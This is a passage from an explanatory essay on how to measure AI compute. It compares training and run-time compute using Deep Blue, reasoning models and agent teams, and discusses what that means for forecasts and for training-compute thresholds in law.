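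The trouble is that an exchange rate only multiplies whatever training a system already has. Deep Blue had almost none, and a billion times zero is still zero. The automatic tuning of its predecessor Deep Thought, at roughly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, could stand in as a starting point. The result then depends almost entirely on the choice of rate:

| Rate used | Training equivalent of Deep Blue (FLOP) |
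|---|---|
| Weaker Hex players | 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Jones's rate, with search measured in operations | 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Jones's rate, with search measured in positions | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Strong Hex players | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The lowest figure is a little above AlexNet's training compute, and the highest is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A different starting point would change every figure. If we counted only 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations of tuning, for example, each would be a thousand times smaller.

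The two middle rows differ because programs use different amounts of computing per position. In one of Jones's Hex players, each node took about 4.1 million FLOP, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed the data. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of at most 40,000 instructions per position. Cutting Deep Blue's work to a single network evaluation therefore reduces operations by a smaller factor than it reduces positions.

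All four figures also extrapolate much too far from the evidence. Jones tested searches of up to 512 nodes, and Deep Blue's were nearly 80 million times larger. It is also unclear whether a rate from Hex would apply to chess. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted similar curves to Connect Four and Pentago, and found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero performed far below those curves. Larger networks might have closed the gap, or the curves may not hold for games as large as chess and Go.

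Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation function did the job that a trained network does in AlphaZero, but the human work behind it does not appear as training compute. A version of Deep Blue that judged positions only by counting pieces could have searched just as many positions, but would have played worse. An exchange rate based only on the amount of search would give both versions the same equivalent in training compute.

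A fairer method would be to keep Deep Blue's search, replace its evaluation function with a neural network, and train the network until the machine played as well as before. The training compute would then measure how much learning was needed to replace the hand-written knowledge. Backgammon provides a close example, since Tesauro's network needed 200,000 games of self-play to match Neurogammon, which used hand-designed features. But the amount of compute depends on the learning method, so it would fall each time researchers found a better one, even though Deep Blue hadn't changed. If the network were slower than the original evaluation function, the machine would also have time to search fewer positions, and whoever made the comparison would have to decide whether to allow for that.

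Another shortcut, squaring the compute of a single run, fails even more badly. Villalobos and Atkinson noticed that running a language model once takes roughly the square root of its training compute. This works quite well for AlexNet, where the square root of training compute is 7 × 10<sup>8</sup>, about half what the network needs to classify a picture. For Deep Blue, a single run could mean one move, which gives 2.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP when squared, or one position, which gives 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup>. These answers are 21 orders of magnitude apart, about the height of the whole chart.

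### Reasoning models

The same gap in the record has reappeared since late 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Each extra token takes another pass through the network, so a user can get a better answer by using more run-time compute, while the model's position on a training-compute chart stays the same.

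In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated an exchange rate for recent models from published benchmark results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models at one level of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A factor of 14 is very close to the rate Jones found for Hex.

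The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the number of operations per token varies between models. Models with less training are usually smaller and use less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as in the standard recipe for language models, a model with a tenth of the training is about a third of the size. Using 14 times as many tokens would take it only about 4.5 times as much compute. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, so better methods may account for some of the difference.

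Ruiloba Portilla also found that more tokens eventually stopped helping in models from every release period. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. The benefit varied a good deal between tests. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, and the larger model had nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

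The benefit of each operation of training compute now depends on the stage of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pre-training, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the effects of reinforcement learning and run-time compute, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 100 times as much run-time compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much run-time compute would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

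Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that run-time compute often gives the better return but questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another group's experiments, a better learning algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in reinforcement learning. The general point seems sound, but the figure describes some early reasoning models rather than a constant.

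Ord's conversion to pre-training is less reliable. An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale?*, cites Jones for the estimate that a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in run-time compute, but Jones's measured rate gives a 225-fold increase.

The best way to divide training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning also changes with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models with 20 million to 680 million parameters and found that, when models had one attempt at each problem, the best share for pre-training fell as the total grew. With 16 attempts, more pre-training sometimes helped the larger models more than further reinforcement learning did. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in ability because their developers divided it differently, and the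 better division depends on how people will use the model.

Plans for run-time use also affect how large a model should be. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model when training and repeated attempts each have a fixed budget. With the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one attempt, a one-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts of the same length. In tests on eight simple tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result for the largest models is an extrapolation.

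Models can use run-time compute for retrieval as well as reasoning. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could look up passages from their own training data while answering. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this helped as much as increasing pre-training compute about fivefold.

### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results. In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on open mathematical problems. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

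According to OpenAI's announcement, which Willison quotes, the Navier–Stokes problem took about 130 billion output tokens, and all the problems together took 300 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. If the model used between 100 billion and a trillion parameters for each token, writing the 130 billion tokens took between 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, not counting what the agents read. The upper figure is nearly as much as all the compute used to train GPT-3.

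A training-compute chart would place this model at the same point even if it had answered only one question. Formal mathematics is also where Villalobos and Atkinson had expected run-time compute to replace the most training. OpenAI's agents had a proof after 88 hours, and another model translated it into the proof-checking language Lean and verified it in 17 more hours.

Deep Blue's 1997 match took about 300,000 times as much computing as the trend line gives for a training run of that year, whereas the Navier–Stokes project used at most about 0.03% of the highest training-compute estimate for any model in 2026. Any single project today uses little computing compared with the training run, and most of what training totals miss is the combined use of a model by millions of people and agents.

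That combined use can quickly take more compute than training did. Training a language model takes about three times as much compute per token as running it, so the totals are equal once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after processing about 6 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The difference comes from a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP/s. Agents keep long records of what they have read and done, and a chip with fast arithmetic but too little memory handles these poorly. A count of operations is therefore an incomplete measure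 even of run-time compute alone.

### What each measure can answer

No single measure covers everything that "compute" means in discussions of AI. The table compares seven measures and applies each to the years from 1960 to 2010.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it would show for 1960–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run training compute | How much arithmetic produced the finished model? | A flat record from 1960 to 1987, then fast growth; no Deep Blue or expert systems |
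| All research compute | How much computing did development take, including failed attempts? | Some computing for every kind of AI, but very few records |
| Run-time compute per task | How much computing does one answer or move take? | About 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP to read a digit in 1989; up to 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> instruction-equivalents for a Deep Blue move |
| Lifetime compute | How much computing did the system use in total? | High totals for popular programs, including chess software; hardly any records of use |
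| Hardware available | What could researchers have run? | About 1 MIPS for a typical program from 1960 to 1990, then rapid growth; far more for chess machines |
| Spending | How much money went into the work? | Growth in US federal AI research from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, salaries included |
| Effective compute | How much training would give the same result with a fixed set of algorithms? | Very little, because few systems took the same tests |

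Counting all research compute would at least give MYCIN and Deep Blue a figure above zero, since their developers tested them on computers. But it would require logs that hardly anyone kept, and outsiders have to estimate the figure even for current companies. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI does this for five large developers, separating research and development from inference. Coding agents are now blurring that division, because the compute they use is inference for the model that writes the code and research compute for the model it helps to build. Epoch AI's data insights include an estimate that use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

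Lifetime compute adds the computing spent on training a system to the computing spent on running it, so the total depends on how much the system is used. AT&T's 1989 digit reader would have used more computing in operation than in training after reading about 890,000 digits, or fewer than 180,000 five-digit zip codes.

Hardware figures set an upper limit on how much computing a group could have done, but the group may have used little of that capacity. The limit also depends on whose hardware we count. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

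Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms:

**effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference year**

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then match one that would have needed 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the previous year's methods. With actual compute for the largest models growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 30-fold a year. Algorithmic progress helps explain how a developer can keep up with competitors whose training runs are much larger. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

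Effective compute has the same circularity as training compute estimated from benchmark scores, because analysts infer the gain in efficiency from performance. It usually can't be calculated for the early decades. MYCIN, NETtalk and Deep Blue had no common test, and no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to all three. Chess is an exception because old and new programs can play each other, but the gain there is in run-time compute.

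### Forecasts

Anyone forecasting from training compute also has to assume how much run-time compute people will use. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that combining techniques that use more run-time compute could save up to two or three orders of magnitude of training compute on some tasks. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes nearly three years to rise a hundredfold. On those tasks, somebody willing to pay for enough run-time compute might therefore have reached a given ability nearly three years earlier than the trend in training compute would imply.

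Developers have since used up part of this margin. Chains of reasoning were optional in 2023 but are built into current models. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also stresses that training and run-time compute can be traded only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Multiplying the training compute figure for every new model by another hundred would be a mistake.

The trend in training compute can miss faster progress in AI, as the arrival of reasoning models suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to these models. Epoch AI's trend for training compute does not reflect the change, having stayed at about fivefold growth a year since 2020. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the recent improvement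 came from run-time compute. The effect of run-time compute is hard to separate from that of training, because reinforcement learning taught the models to make good use of long chains of reasoning.

Price matters as well as compute, since few people will pay $50,000 for a result. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Ruiloba Portilla found a median 73-fold fall per year on a different set of benchmarks, so the speed of the decline is still very uncertain.

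A limited supply of computing could slow the spread of these abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* projected that demand for tokens would exceed the available computing if trends continued, particularly for agents. Those who could pay would keep access to the strongest models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

### Training thresholds in law

Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. But a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for whether the model will run for a second or a week on each task.

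In Ruiloba Portilla's data, a model somewhat below such a line could use 14 times as many tokens to match the science score of a model with ten times as much training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, another essay by Ord, similarly concludes from the older studies that ten times as much run-time compute is often worth about three to ten times as much pre-training.

Ruiloba Portilla still considers training thresholds useful, because run-time gains level off and models with more training do better at any given number of tokens. The analysis is about an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement is much stricter than any current law. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also set a limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training,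 the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

The evidence supports using training-compute thresholds as a first filter, with some margin for run-time compute. Legislators could set the threshold lower, as Anthropic has recommended for large developers in the United States, though that would also cover more harmless models. Regulators could also test models near the threshold with far more run-time compute than ordinary users buy. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested such tests to see which abilities would become widely available once costs had fallen.

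Run-time compute is harder to classify when its output is used for training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for policy depend on whether developers use the extra run-time compute to serve customers or to train their own models. A model can reason at length about many problems, and its best answers can then become training data for a successor. AlphaGo Zero learned in much this way, and the usual definition counts the compute used for its games against itself as training compute.

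A legal definition has to settle the same question for language models. If it left out the computing used to generate training data, a developer could stay below the threshold by generating more data with an existing model and using less computing in the final training run. Ruiloba Portilla found that falling run-time costs and the trend towards smaller models make this easier, but public data are not enough to tell how much developers rely on it.
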